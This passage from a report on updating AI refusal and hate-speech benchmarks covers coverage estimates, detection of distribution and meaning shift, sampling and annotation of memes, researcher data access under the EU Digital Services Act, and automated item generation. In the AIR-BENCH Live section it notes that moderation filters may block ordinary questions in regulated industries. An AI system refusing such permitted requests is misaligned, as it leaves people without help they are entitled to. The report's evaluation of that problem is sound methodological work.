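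| Uncovered share | Lowest possible true rate | Highest possible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 80.1% | 91.1% |
| 15% | 76.5% | 91.5% |
| 21% | 71.1% | 92.1% |

The possible error is lopsided. At 15% uncovered, the published 90% could be 13.5 points too high but only 1.5 points too low.

A maintainer can use these limits to decide when to collect new evidence. If a company requires a model to be safe at least 85% of the time, the old score is enough to show this only while (1 − *u*) × 90% is at least 85%, where *u* is the uncovered share. That holds up to about *u* = 5.6%. At 15%, the old score is not enough to show whether the model meets the requirement.

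The maintainer can get more evidence with little extra work by running the model on the 30 uncovered posts. For a refusal benchmark, someone must first write an instruction to go with each post. If the model is safe on 21 of the 30, or 70%, the estimate of the true rate becomes 76.5 + 0.15 × 70 = 87%. With only 30 posts, the model's rate on uncovered content could be anywhere from 52% to 83%, which puts the true rate between about 84% and 89% if the uncovered share is exactly 15%. That range is 5 points wide instead of 15, but it still includes 85%, so this company would need more posts. If the model had been safe on 27 of the 30, the best estimate would have stayed at 90% despite the gap in coverage.

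Even if all 200 posts have a counterpart, the uncovered share could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5%. With 50 posts, it could be as high as 6%.

A biased sample is a bigger danger than a small one. If the maintainer finds fresh posts by searching for known slang, most of them will match the benchmark, which was probably built using the same slang, and the estimate of *u* will be too low. If 200 posts copy five viral templates, they provide little more information than five posts. Matching also can't detect concept shift, because a fresh post may perfectly match a benchmark item whose label is outdated.

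### Training a classifier to tell old items from fresh ones

Matching by hand relies on someone's judgement of what counts as the same content, but a classifier can compare old and fresh items without it. The maintainer mixes the two sets, trains the classifier on half of the mixture to guess which items are fresh, and tests it on the other half. If its guesses are clearly better than chance, the two sets differ in some way.

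The classifier's confidence in each guess is also useful. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) shows how it relates to the frequency of content in the two samples:

frequency in fresh sample ÷ frequency in benchmark = (probability of fresh ÷ probability of old) × (number of old items ÷ number of fresh items)

When the classifier is trained on equal numbers of old and fresh items, a post it rates 90% likely to be fresh belongs to a kind of content about nine times as common now as in the benchmark. If the probabilities are accurate, the maintainer can use these ratios to reweight the old items to match the current mix, but only for kinds of content the benchmark already includes.

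In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured how often such methods detect a change. They altered sets of small pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects by adding noise to some pictures, rotating some, or removing most of one class, then tested whether each method detected the change. The old-versus-fresh classifier detected 28% of the changes with 200 pictures from the altered set, 51% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000.

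Another method detected more of the shifts: 51% with 200 pictures and 70% with 1,000. It used a classifier already trained for the original task, such as recognising digits, and compared its output scores on the two sets. A benchmark maintainer could do the same with an existing moderation model by comparing its harm scores on old and new posts. This would miss new content that gets the same scores as the old.

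Small changes were hard to detect even with the better method. When only 10% of the pictures were altered, it detected the change 28% of the time with 200 pictures and 66% of the time with 10,000. In the example above, two people reading 200 fresh posts found 30 (15%) that had no counterpart, but a statistical test on the same posts might well have found nothing. The comparison is rough, because Rabanser and colleagues tested only images and used artificial changes. Still, a negative result from a small sample is weak evidence that a benchmark is current.

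A test can also detect a difference that doesn't matter. The researchers found one between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, even though the split is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference was real but didn't reduce the model's accuracy. Old and fresh memes differ in many equally unimportant ways, including image size, watermarks and the platform they came from. One safeguard is to take both sets from the same platform and train a second classifier on harmless posts from the two periods. If it separates old from fresh just as well as the first, the difference probably has little to do with harm.

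For these reasons, a statistically significant difference shouldn't trigger an update by itself. Rabanser and colleagues recommend labelling the items that the classifier is most confident are new and checking whether the model under test gets them wrong. They could approximate the model's accuracy by labelling only 0.1% to 1% as many items as were in the full sample. A benchmark would need an update if these items included a harmful format it lacks, or if the model scored much lower on them than on old items. The score on these items covers only the newest-looking content, so it can't replace the overall score.

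### Relabelling old items

None of this shows whether the old labels are still right. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) presents DetectShift, a set of tests that separate changes in the content from changes in how the same content is labelled. A third test covers changes in how common each label is, which was the main problem with the yearly Reddit scores. The tests work on text and images, and their statistics are comparable, so a maintainer with labelled fresh posts could see which change is largest.

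A more direct way to look for concept shift is to have current annotators label a random sample of old items without seeing the stored labels. The content is identical, so only the judgements can differ.

Annotators disagree even when nothing has changed, as they often did on the Reddit comments Haber and colleagues studied. The maintainer therefore needs to know how often current annotators disagree with each other. Suppose two of them each label the same 200 old items. They differ from each other on 10% of items and from the stored labels on 12%. The 2-point gap is well within the margin of error of about 6 points, so it is not evidence of concept shift. A 25% difference from the stored labels would be. The comparison is fair only if each label comes from the same number of people and everyone follows the same guidelines. If the policy on what counts as harmful has changed since the original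 labeling, a second round with the new guidelines will show how many labels that affects.

The pattern of disagreements can also help show whether meanings have changed. Ordinary disagreement tends to go both ways and is spread across the items. If most of the changed labels go from harmless to harmful, and the items share a few words or images, the meaning of those words or images has probably changed. Annotators can confirm this by saying what each doubtful item would mean if someone posted it today and what it probably meant at the time.

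A maintainer should correct any label that is clearly wrong, however few there are. Whether to check the whole benchmark depends on how close the models' scores are. If 10 of 200 sampled labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. Errors at that rate can change a model's score by more than 4 points, which is enough to reorder models a point or two apart.

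A random sample will usually miss a change that affects a single word. If 50 of a benchmark's 50,000 items contain the word, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. It is more efficient to identify which words have changed and read every item that contains them.

### Finding words whose meaning has changed

*HALTT*, published in November 2026, is an attempt to build such a list for English. Its researchers looked for words that have acquired a hateful meaning while keeping a harmless one, such as "snowflake". They started with nine existing lists of offensive words and filtered them in stages:

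| Stage | Words left |
|---|---|
| Merge the nine lists | 21,263 |
| Drop words shorter than four letters, plurals, and words without a usable entry in Wiktionary, a free online dictionary | 6,696 |
| Keep words with an offensive and a neutral sense, at most 30 definitions, and at least four uses in both old newspapers and modern posts (at most 100,000 uses in total) | 2,503 |
| Ask a small language model whether the definitions include an offensive and a harmless meaning | 522 |
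| Ask two larger models to judge the words by early 20th-century and present-day standards, and keep those with different verdicts | 23 |
| Check definitions and examples by hand | 19 |

The newspapers date from 1770 to 1964 and the modern posts from 2001 to 2024. At the fourth stage, the researchers hid the word and gave the model, Qwen3-4B, only the definitions. Language models tend to assume that a word that is offensive today was always offensive, and hiding the word removes that association. Adding example quotations made the filter almost useless, leaving 2,427 words instead of 522.

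At the fifth stage, the researchers told two Gemini 3 models to act as a linguist from the early 20th century and, separately, as a modern one. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their words, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times, pooled its answers, and kept the words that appeared in both pools. The final list depends on the number of runs, since each extra run can add words to a pool.

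To check that the filters weren't discarding real cases, the researchers tracked five control words, "karen", "snowflake", "ratchet", "shill" and "thuggish", and all five passed every stage. This is limited evidence because the researchers picked typical examples in advance, which were probably easy to find. The prompt for the early 20th-century linguist also names "snowflake" and another of the final nineteen words as inoffensive, which gives the model half the answer for both. Even if the five had been a random sample of shifted words, a method that finds only 55% of such words would keep all five about one time in twenty.

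HALTT could still help a maintainer. It gives harmless and hateful definitions for each word, 117 definitions in total, so the maintainer can search a benchmark for the words and check which meaning each label is based on. The list can also provide pairs of test sentences, such as one about curry as food and one using the word as a slur, to check whether a model flags both.

It is much less useful as an early warning. A word can enter only if it is already on one of nine lists of offensive words, which date from 2018 to 2024, has an offensive sense in Wiktionary, and appears in a newspaper collection that ends in 1964. The number 271, the Holocaust-denial code in Agartha videos, is too short to pass the length filter, and the hashtag #ednotedsheeran doesn't qualify because it has no older, harmless meaning. Even "gammon", whose use as an insult is well documented, isn't among the nineteen.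 Any method that starts from existing lexicons records a shift only after lexicographers or volunteers have noticed it, and by then a benchmark may have had the wrong label for years.

Starting from dated posts is faster. McGillivray and colleagues did this when they looked for changes within two years. The usual approach is to collect every use of a word in two periods, turn each use into a vector that represents its context, and measure the average distance between the old and new uses. A large distance means people use the word in different contexts, which can happen because of a news event as well as a new meaning, so annotators need to check the resulting list of words. When they confirm a new hateful meaning, the maintainer should immediately review every item containing the word, since there will usually be few.

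### Comparing model rankings

The most expensive check is to run a range of models on both the old benchmark and a labelled fresh sample, then compare the two rankings. This tests whether the benchmark still identifies the better model, which is what many of its users care about. It doesn't test whether the scores are still accurate. If every model does 20 points worse on fresh content, the ranking stays the same even though the published scores are all 20 points too high for current content.

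Rank correlations are imprecise when they are based on as few models as most maintainers can test. Even the 20 models that Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked were too few for a precise result. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.24 to 0.90. A fixed rule such as "update if the correlation falls below 0.8" would therefore be triggered by chance.

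The maintainer can use the old benchmark to set a fairer standard. If the fresh sample has 200 posts, the maintainer can draw two separate sets of 200 old items, rank the models on each, calculate the correlation between the two rankings, and repeat this many times. These correlations show how closely rankings agree when the content hasn't aged. If they are usually around 0.85 and almost never below 0.7, a correlation of 0.8 between the rankings on old and fresh content is no cause for concern, while 0.5 is good evidence that the benchmark no longer ranks models correctly.

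Someone choosing between two models can more simply compare those two directly. Suppose model A is safe on 94% of old items and model B on 90%, but on 200 fresh posts A scores 80% and B 84%. The order has reversed, but the margin of error on the fresh difference is about 8 points, so the reversal may be chance. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 700 posts, or fewer if the two models mostly fail on the same ones. A reversal that persists in the larger sample is a clear reason to update the benchmark, because anyone relying on the old scores would choose the wrong model.

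### Where fresh content comes from

All of these checks except comparing dates and relabelling need recent content, and each source has its own bias. Public posts are the natural source for a benchmark that tests whether models recognise harm. Meme archives such as Know Your Meme record when a format appeared and how it spread, which helps with dating, but a format usually gets an entry only after it has become popular. User reports arrive quickly and include a complaint, but they leave out coded content that most users don't understand, which is often what the benchmark lacks.

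Product logs, which record the requests people send to a model, are the best source for checking whether a refusal benchmark is current. Only the company that runs the model has these logs, and it usually can't publish them for privacy reasons. It could still compare a sample of harmful requests from the logs with a public benchmark and publish only the share that the benchmark doesn't cover. Outsiders could then judge the benchmark's coverage without seeing anyone's messages.

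Outside researchers have lost much of their access to platform posts. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later. The main legal remedy is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million EU users to give researchers data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes for obtaining this data.

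Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for data that is already public, for example through a searchable library of posts. According to the European Commission (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and need it for research on systemic risks, which include the spread of illegal content. They don't have to belong to a university, and platforms can't refuse them for being outside the EU. The Commission confirmed both points in its decision against X, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

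Platforms have been slow to comply. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The Commission fined X in December 2025. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X has since promised to give eligible researchers free access and to drop the contract terms that forbid them to scrape public posts. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026, although a board of national regulators had called it insufficient, and gave X six months to carry it out. Researchers will therefore not know until early 2027 whether access to X has improved.

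Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act covers non-public data held by platforms, which could include records of the posts they flagged as harmful. This access route opened on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Applicants must belong to a research organisation and get approval from a national regulator, usually the Irish one because most of the platforms are based in Ireland. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one early application that was rejected. In September 2026, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any applications, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services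 Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026).

The Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Reddit is a common source of hate speech data, so adding it could help benchmark maintainers. ChatGPT could matter even more for refusal benchmarks, since its logs contain the requests that outsiders can't see. But the Commission classified it as a search engine, and it is unclear how much of users' conversations researchers could obtain, if any.

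Article 40 only partly suits benchmark maintenance. Its rule on commercial interests excludes AI companies that maintain their own benchmarks, and researchers have to present the work as a study of risks in the EU. They must also limit the scope of requests for non-public data and apply separately for each platform, while a maintainer needs a small sample from several platforms every year. According to Bruns' notes, Weller advised combining legal access with scraping and data donation, in which users download their own data from a platform and pass it on. Donated data is especially useful for estimating coverage because it can show what people saw, and so how many views a new format gets as well as how many posts. For a benchmark's next release, a university team can realistically plan on public posts and donations, and treat non-public data as a possible source for later releases.

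## Collecting and labelling new posts and memes

A maintainer whose benchmark is out of date needs new items for its next dated, numbered release. The maintainer can put real posts and memes directly into a recognition test, or pair them with written instructions for a refusal test, as MemeSafetyBench does. How the maintainer chooses the posts and memes determines what the new score measures.

### Population and sample size

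The first step is to write down which content the score should describe. "Hateful memes" is too vague, but "English-language memes attacking an ethnic or religious group, posted on Reddit or X between July and December 2026" is specific enough for a collector to know where to look and what to leave out. *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws its sample from comments collected between May 2025 and February 2026 on the 5,000 most-subscribed YouTube channels in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. Its results describe popular channels, and comments on small extremist channels could look quite different.

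The next decision is how many items to collect. Suppose a model recognises about 65% of harmful posts, and the maintainer wants to notice if that rate changes by 5 points between releases. By convention, the comparison should give a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed (5% significance) and detect a real 5-point change 80% of the time (80% power). If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each release needs this many items:

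*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a rise from 65% to 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.21) / 0.0025, or about 1,370. For a fall to 60% it gives about 1,470, so 1,400 is a reasonable target. Smaller changes need far more items:

| Rise from 65% | Harmful items needed in each release |
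|---|---|
| 10 points | 330 |
| 5 points | 1,370 |
| 3 points | 3,880 |
| 2 points | 8,790 |

To detect a 5-point change separately in each of ten harm categories, the maintainer needs about 1,400 items per category, or 14,000 in total.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but memes in the same format are not. If there are five memes per format and the model's results within a format have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of memes grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 2,500. Collecting more formats is usually better than collecting more memes in each format.

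### Random samples and keyword searches

In a random sample, every post has the same chance of selection, so the sample shows how common each kind of harm is. But harmful posts are rare, so maintainers have to label many posts to find a few harmful ones. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, drew 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages from a complete record of one day, 21 September 2022. On average, 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, a maintainer would have to label about 480,000 tweets to find 1,400 hateful ones.

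The rate depends on the definition of harm. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, found an average rate of 0.7%. One reason for the difference is that it counted attacks on political groups, which made up as much as 66% of the hate in German tweets. The 2026 study followed Twitter's own policy, which didn't protect those groups.

Most researchers avoid the cost of random sampling by searching for keywords. *Web(er) of Hate*, a 2025 survey of hate speech datasets, counted 73 that used keyword searches and found few that used random sampling.

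Keyword searches are efficient, but they change the mix of comments collected. Koch and colleagues compared keyword and random sampling and found that comments about gender, hostile or not, made up 66% of the keyword sample but only 24% to 35% of the random samples. Keyword searches also can't find code words that nobody has listed yet. The researchers therefore took 1,500 comments per country by keyword, 1,500 at random and 200 that contained none of the keywords. They also took at most 20 comments for each keyword to keep a few common words from dominating the sample.

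Another option is to select the posts that a classifier scores as most likely to be hateful. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian tweets, found that 25% of posts chosen this way were hateful, compared with 31% for keywords, but that the hateful posts were more varied. A benchmark built only from these posts would lack the hateful posts that classifiers miss. In the 2026 Twitter study, the 3.2% of tweets that the best classifier scored highest contained about half of the hateful ones. Out of 100,000 tweets, about 145 hateful ones would be in the top 3,200 and another 145 in the remaining 96,800.

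A maintainer can label all of the high-scoring posts and a random tenth of the rest, then count each harmful post found in the rest ten times. This keeps the sample representative and takes much less work than labelling every post, but the few posts counted ten times make the estimate less precise.

### Sampling around news events

Random sampling is a slow way to find new formats. If a format makes up 0.1% of harmful memes, a random sample of 1,400 has a one-in-four chance of missing it. Searching for posts about a major news event can find new formats within days, but it exaggerates how common they are.

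*Offline events and online hate* (Lupu, Sear and colleagues, 2023) tracked 1,150 hate communities on six platforms from June 2019 to December 2020. After a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, racial hate posts in the Facebook communities rose tenfold within days, and a month later they were still five times their earlier level. If racial hate normally made up 20% of hateful posts, a tenfold rise with no other change would bring it to 71%, and a benchmark collected that week would mostly test for racial hate.

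Other kinds of hate rose too. Across all the platforms, attacks based on sexual orientation or gender identity increased by 75% and antisemitic posts by 40%. A search limited to words about the protests would have missed many of these posts. Users of the Russian platform VKontakte reacted little, so the choice of platform also affects what an event sample contains.

The best approach is to take both an event sample and a random sample, and keep them separate. The event sample supplies examples of new formats, and the random sample determines how much each format counts towards the score. If an event search finds 100 memes in a new format, but only 2% of harmful memes in the random sample use that format, the 100 memes together should make up 2% of the score. The random sample should also cover many days, since a single day may fall just after a major event. RepMD spread its collection over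 the year by gathering memes every quarter.

### What to record about each item

The maintainer should record each item's platform, language, post date, collection date and collection method, including any search terms. For a meme, the earliest known date of the format is also useful. Without these details, nobody can later reweight the items or tell which are out of date.

Collection delays matter because posts disappear. Tonneau and colleagues collected tweets about ten minutes after posting and checked them again five months later. By then, 20% of the hateful tweets had gone. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, after adjusting for other differences. A maintainer who collects posts months after they were posted will therefore find too few scams.

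### Weighting by frequency or severity

If every harmful post counts equally, the score mostly reflects common, milder harms. About 9% of the hateful tweets in the 2026 study were violent, so a sample of 1,400 would contain roughly 120 violent ones. Suppose a model recognises 90% of ordinary hateful posts but only 60% of violent ones. Its score is 87% if every post counts equally, but 75% if the two groups count equally.

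Choosing severity weights means deciding which harms matter most, and people disagree about that. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to AI models on a scale from 0 to 100. Requests involving direct dangers, such as self-harm or harm to children, tended to get higher ratings than those involving psychological or social harm. Ratings also varied between people, and those with more experience of toxic content online tended to give higher ones.

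The main score should be weighted by frequency, with separate scores for the most severe harms. Readers who care most about violent threats can look directly at the score for those threats. The maintainer should collect extra examples of severe harms, because a rate measured on 120 items has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points.

Frequency can be measured in posts or in views. To estimate what people see, Tonneau and colleagues drew a second sample in which a tweet's chance of selection was proportional to its early likes, replies and shares. This sampling method suits a benchmark for moderation tools because a widely seen post can do more harm than one that few people see.

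Formats that have gone out of use should stop counting towards the main score but stay in a separate group, because keeping them takes almost no effort and old material often returns. The Agartha videos revived a nineteenth-century myth, and the AfD politician's video revived a medieval accusation. A sensible rule is to move a format to the separate group when it is absent from two random samples in a row. If a format doesn't appear among 1,400 harmful memes, its share is probably below 0.2%.

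### Why a new meme needs context

Annotators can't label a meme correctly if they don't know what it refers to. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) showed 300 memes to people in five countries, with the captions translated into their languages. One caption read "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German annotators judged the meme hateful. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over events in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a dispute over refugees. Someone who hasn't heard of this has little reason to see the caption as hateful.

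It is also hard to predict what annotators won't know. *MemeBridge* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese participants identified the correct explanation of American memes only 58.8% of the time. American participants predicted how people from other cultures would misunderstand the memes, but their predictions often didn't match the Chinese participants' mistakes.

Software can gather some of the missing background. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MemeTrace*, present an AI agent that researches a meme and writes a report on its origin, spread, meaning and possible harms. It works in stages, and after each search a language model decides whether the evidence is sufficient:

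1. The agent reads the text in the image and looks for similar memes in an archive of 21,305 entries from Know Your Meme.
2. If the archive isn't enough, it runs a reverse image search and reads the five most promising pages.
3. If gaps remain, it searches the web for names and objects in the meme, then for specific missing facts, and repeats this until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit, set at five rounds by default.

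One test meme shows Donald Trump negotiating tariffs with a penguin. GPT-4o without search described the scene as general political satire. MemeTrace, which also uses GPT-4o, found that the meme referred to an April 2025 tariff on islands inhabited by penguins but not people.

Shao and colleagues tested the agent on Meme100, a set of 100 memes. They found the recent ones by searching for major events and keeping posts with more than 5,000 interactions, and added well-known templates more than ten years old. The set therefore favours popular memes, which are easier to research than obscure ones. Three experts rated the correctness of each report from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written it. All three belonged to the research team, so two outside volunteers also rated reports on 20 of the memes:

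| System | Correctness, research team (100 memes) | Correctness, outside raters (20 memes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 4.21 | 4.05 |
| GPT-4o with its built-in web search | Not rated | 4.58 |
| MemeTrace | 4.84 | 4.78 |

The outside ratings support the main result, but ordinary web search accounts for nearly three quarters of the improvement in them. A maintainer could therefore get most of the benefit from any current model that can search the web. The improvement was also smaller for the correctness of the safety assessment, which matters most for labelling. The research team rated MemeTrace 4.67 on this measure and GPT-4o without search 4.40.

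These reports are most useful as background for human annotators. The maintainer should show annotators the evidence about a meme's origin but hide the agent's safety verdict, which could sway their judgement. Each report takes about two minutes and costs about 13 cents, so reports on 1,400 memes would cost roughly $180. The reports help only if someone has already explained the meme online. For a format that is a few days old, the maintainer may need to ask a monitoring group or someone who knows the community.

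### Labelling and review

Annotators need written guidelines and practice before they start. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues had annotators label batches of 100 practice posts until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Three people then labelled each tweet independently, and the majority decided its label.

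The 2026 study added two checks. The researchers hid four known examples of harmful content in every batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who missed any of them had to redo the batch. The lead researcher also reviewed every tweet that even one annotator had called hateful. This review catches mistakes in a rare category, but it makes the final labels depend heavily on one person, so a second reviewer should check a sample.

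Raw agreement can be misleading when most posts are harmless. In *HateDay*, all three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets, mostly because so few tweets were hateful. The larger 2026 dataset scored only 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance.

A new release is a convenient time to relabel old items. The maintainer can mix a few hundred of them, unmarked, into the new batches, so that the same people label both. They should keep both the old and new labels, each with its date and guideline version, because overwriting the old labels would erase the evidence of any change in meaning.

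### When annotators disagree

Benchmark developers have different views on low agreement among labellers. Li and colleagues interviewed one developer who held repeated training sessions and group discussions to help clinical experts agree on what counted as harm, and another who thought that safety is subjective and that a benchmark should represent the full range of opinion.

The right response to disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes: mistakes, unclear guidelines and differences in values. An annotator who is supposed to judge only a model's answer may mistakenly judge the user's request as well, which calls for better training. A rule against "offensive language" is unclear and needs rewriting if it doesn't specify whether quotations used for teaching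 count. If people understand the rule and still disagree, the maintainer has to decide whose judgement the benchmark should represent.

When annotators disagree mostly about particular categories, the guideline may be poor. The annotators of *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, agreed closely on whether a meme was hateful (0.91 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement) but less on the type of hate (0.75). A maintainer who sees this pattern can add examples of the difficult categories to the guideline and have annotators label the same items again. If agreement improves, the guideline was probably part of the problem.

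Differences between communities show up when their members agree more with each other than with outsiders. In *Multi3Hate*, the majority labels of two countries matched on 74% of memes on average, compared with 79% for randomly mixed groups of annotators. Nationality therefore explains only a small part of the average disagreement, since even the mixed groups differed on 21% of memes. Nationality mattered more for the United States and India, which matched on 67%. When people with ties to both countries explained those disagreements, about 85% of their reasons were cultural, such as different social norms.

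The cause of disagreement isn't always clear. In *GENDIS*, annotators disagreed on whether a comment was negative, positive or neutral for 18.9% of the comments they agreed were about gender in Nigeria, compared with 1.0% in India. The guidelines were the same, and phrases like "big boy" can be either praise or plain description. But each country had only three annotators, so one person with unusual views could have caused much of the difference.

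One member of a community can't speak for all of it. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes varied attitudes towards reclaimed slurs within the communities that use them. To label posts and memes that use these slurs, the maintainer needs several annotators from the community concerned.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that high agreement between annotators doesn't prove their labels are right, because they can all make the same mistake. If none of them knows about Agartha, they will all label a meme of a man with a can of White Monster as harmless.

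The benchmark should therefore keep every annotator's label, not just the majority label, along with relevant background such as the annotator's country. Koch and colleagues also record whether annotators agreed that a comment was unclear or disagreed about its label. Keeping every label lets maintainers score models against the spread of human opinion, as *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes. If 60% of annotators call a meme hateful and a model gives it a 90% probability, the model is 30 percentage points too confident, even though its answer matches the majority.

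### Privacy, deleted posts and annotator welfare

People who post publicly haven't necessarily agreed to appear in a benchmark. Lupu and colleagues collected no usernames or other information about users. Tonneau and colleagues went further in their 2026 study by publishing tweet IDs and labels without the text. Anyone with access to the platform can use the IDs to retrieve tweets that are still online.

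This respects people's decision to delete a post, but it makes the benchmark shrink over time, so two teams that download it a year apart will test their models on different items. Tonneau and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a missing tweet had been deleted by its author or by Twitter. One solution is for the maintainer to keep a secure private copy, run models on it for other researchers, and remove posts when their authors ask. The maintainer should then announce each removal, since it can change the score.

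Annotators need protection too. Tonneau and colleagues screened their annotators, warned them about the content, and let them withdraw at any time. Raters of the MemeTrace reports could skip items. The sampling method also affects daily exposure to harmful content. Someone labelling random tweets sees about three hateful ones per thousand, while someone labelling a batch chosen by keyword or classifier may see hundreds. Mixing harmless posts into these batches and limiting daily hours would spread out the exposure. The harmless posts can also be used to test for false alarms.

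## Generating new test items automatically

Collecting and labelling real posts is slow, while language models can write thousands of test items in a day. Several research teams have therefore built systems that use models to update benchmarks with little human work. But a model can reword last year's hoax a hundred times without adding any new hoaxes to the benchmark. How much new content a system adds depends on the material its models start from. Of three recent systems, one starts from new regulation, one from old memes and one from the items of an existing benchmark.

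### New categories from new regulation

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which appeared in July 2026, updates AIR-BENCH 2024, a text benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The 2024 release took its list of 314 risks from government regulation and company policies. The new system looks for regulation that the list doesn't cover and writes requests to test it. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, does most of the work:

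1. A program searches 16 government and policy sources, including the US Congress, the EU's AI Office and China's internet regulator.
2. The model extracts individual clauses and translates them into English. Two filters keep clauses about a concrete harm that a request could test, such as fraud or hate speech, and drop those about committees or budgets.
3. The model splits each clause into separate risks and compares them with the existing list, working down from four broad areas to specific entries. It matches each risk to an entry or proposes a new one, and a further check removes duplicates.
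4. For each new entry, the model drafts eight requests. It imitates a different randomly chosen person each time, which varies the style. The larger GPT-5.4 criticises each draft, and the smaller model revises it once or twice.
5. The system keeps five drafts, adds versions that are meant to be harder to refuse, and has another model translate them all into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

People review the clauses and the proposed categories. They can also choose the best five drafts, but if they don't, the system keeps the first five.

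In its first run, the system found 31 clauses describing new risks and turned them into 21 new categories, for a total of 335. Seventeen of the clauses came from the United States, including ten from one document by the standards agency NIST, and six came from China. The new categories include theft of a model's weights, autonomous cyberattacks, AI-generated media that manipulates elections, and violations of children's privacy. The system also rewrote the requests in all 314 old categories, and the new requests were slightly harder on average than the 2024 ones.

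Rewording old items could never have produced these categories. But regulation is a poor guide to what circulates online, and none of the harms listed above is a meme format, a code word or a particular hoax. The matching step makes this worse because only new categories automatically get new requests. If a regulator published a warning about Agartha videos, the system would probably match it to an existing hate speech category and store the clause there, so the benchmark would still have no item about Agartha. *AgenticEval* (2025) describes another system that turns regulation into test questions and refines them over several rounds. It has the same gap because it also depends on regulation.

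The new categories also have little effect on the overall score. The evaluation used two requests per category in four languages, or 2,680 in total, so the 21 new categories accounted for about 6% of them. If a model scores 0.60 on the old categories and 0.30 on the new ones, its overall score is still 0.58. A maintainer who adds categories should therefore publish a separate score for them.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity benchmarks, argues that a benchmark should work like a consumer price index, with a representative basket of tasks that changes as the real world does. A price index also gives more weight to the goods people buy most. AIR-BENCH Live adds new tasks but weights every category equally, however rarely people make such requests. Each model's misinformation score seems to come from only eight answers, because every published score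 in that category is a multiple of one sixteenth and each answer scores 0, 0.5 or 1. That would be two requests, each in four languages, which is too few to cover even one month's hoaxes.

### Perfect scores that measure a filter

AIR-BENCH Live tested 14 models, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. Twelve models had average scores between 0.17 (Mistral Large) and 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored 1.00 because a moderation filter in front of each model blocked every request, and blocked requests counted as refusals.

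The two perfect scores therefore measure the filters. Without them, the models did well but not perfectly in the companies' own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a public document about the model's testing) reports harmless responses to 97.98% of harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports acceptable answers in 82.2% of a deliberately difficult set of harassment conversations. These tests used different requests from AIR-BENCH Live, so they don't predict how either model would have scored on it without a filter.

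The benchmark also had no harmless requests, so it couldn't show whether the filters block too much. They may, since they stopped every request in a category about advice in heavily regulated industries, where six of the other twelve models scored below 0.10. If most models treat such requests as harmless, a filter that blocks all of them may also block many ordinary questions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 0.36% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, but that figure excludes the filter too.

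A score that includes the filter is useful to a company that will use the model through the same service, since its users will get the same protection. It misleads anyone who wants to know whether the models themselves are becoming safer. Including the filter also ranks both models above Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score of 0.89 reflects its own answers. Maintainers should record whether the model or a filter stopped each request, publish the two results separately, and send harmless requests on the same topics through the same service.

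### New captions on old memes
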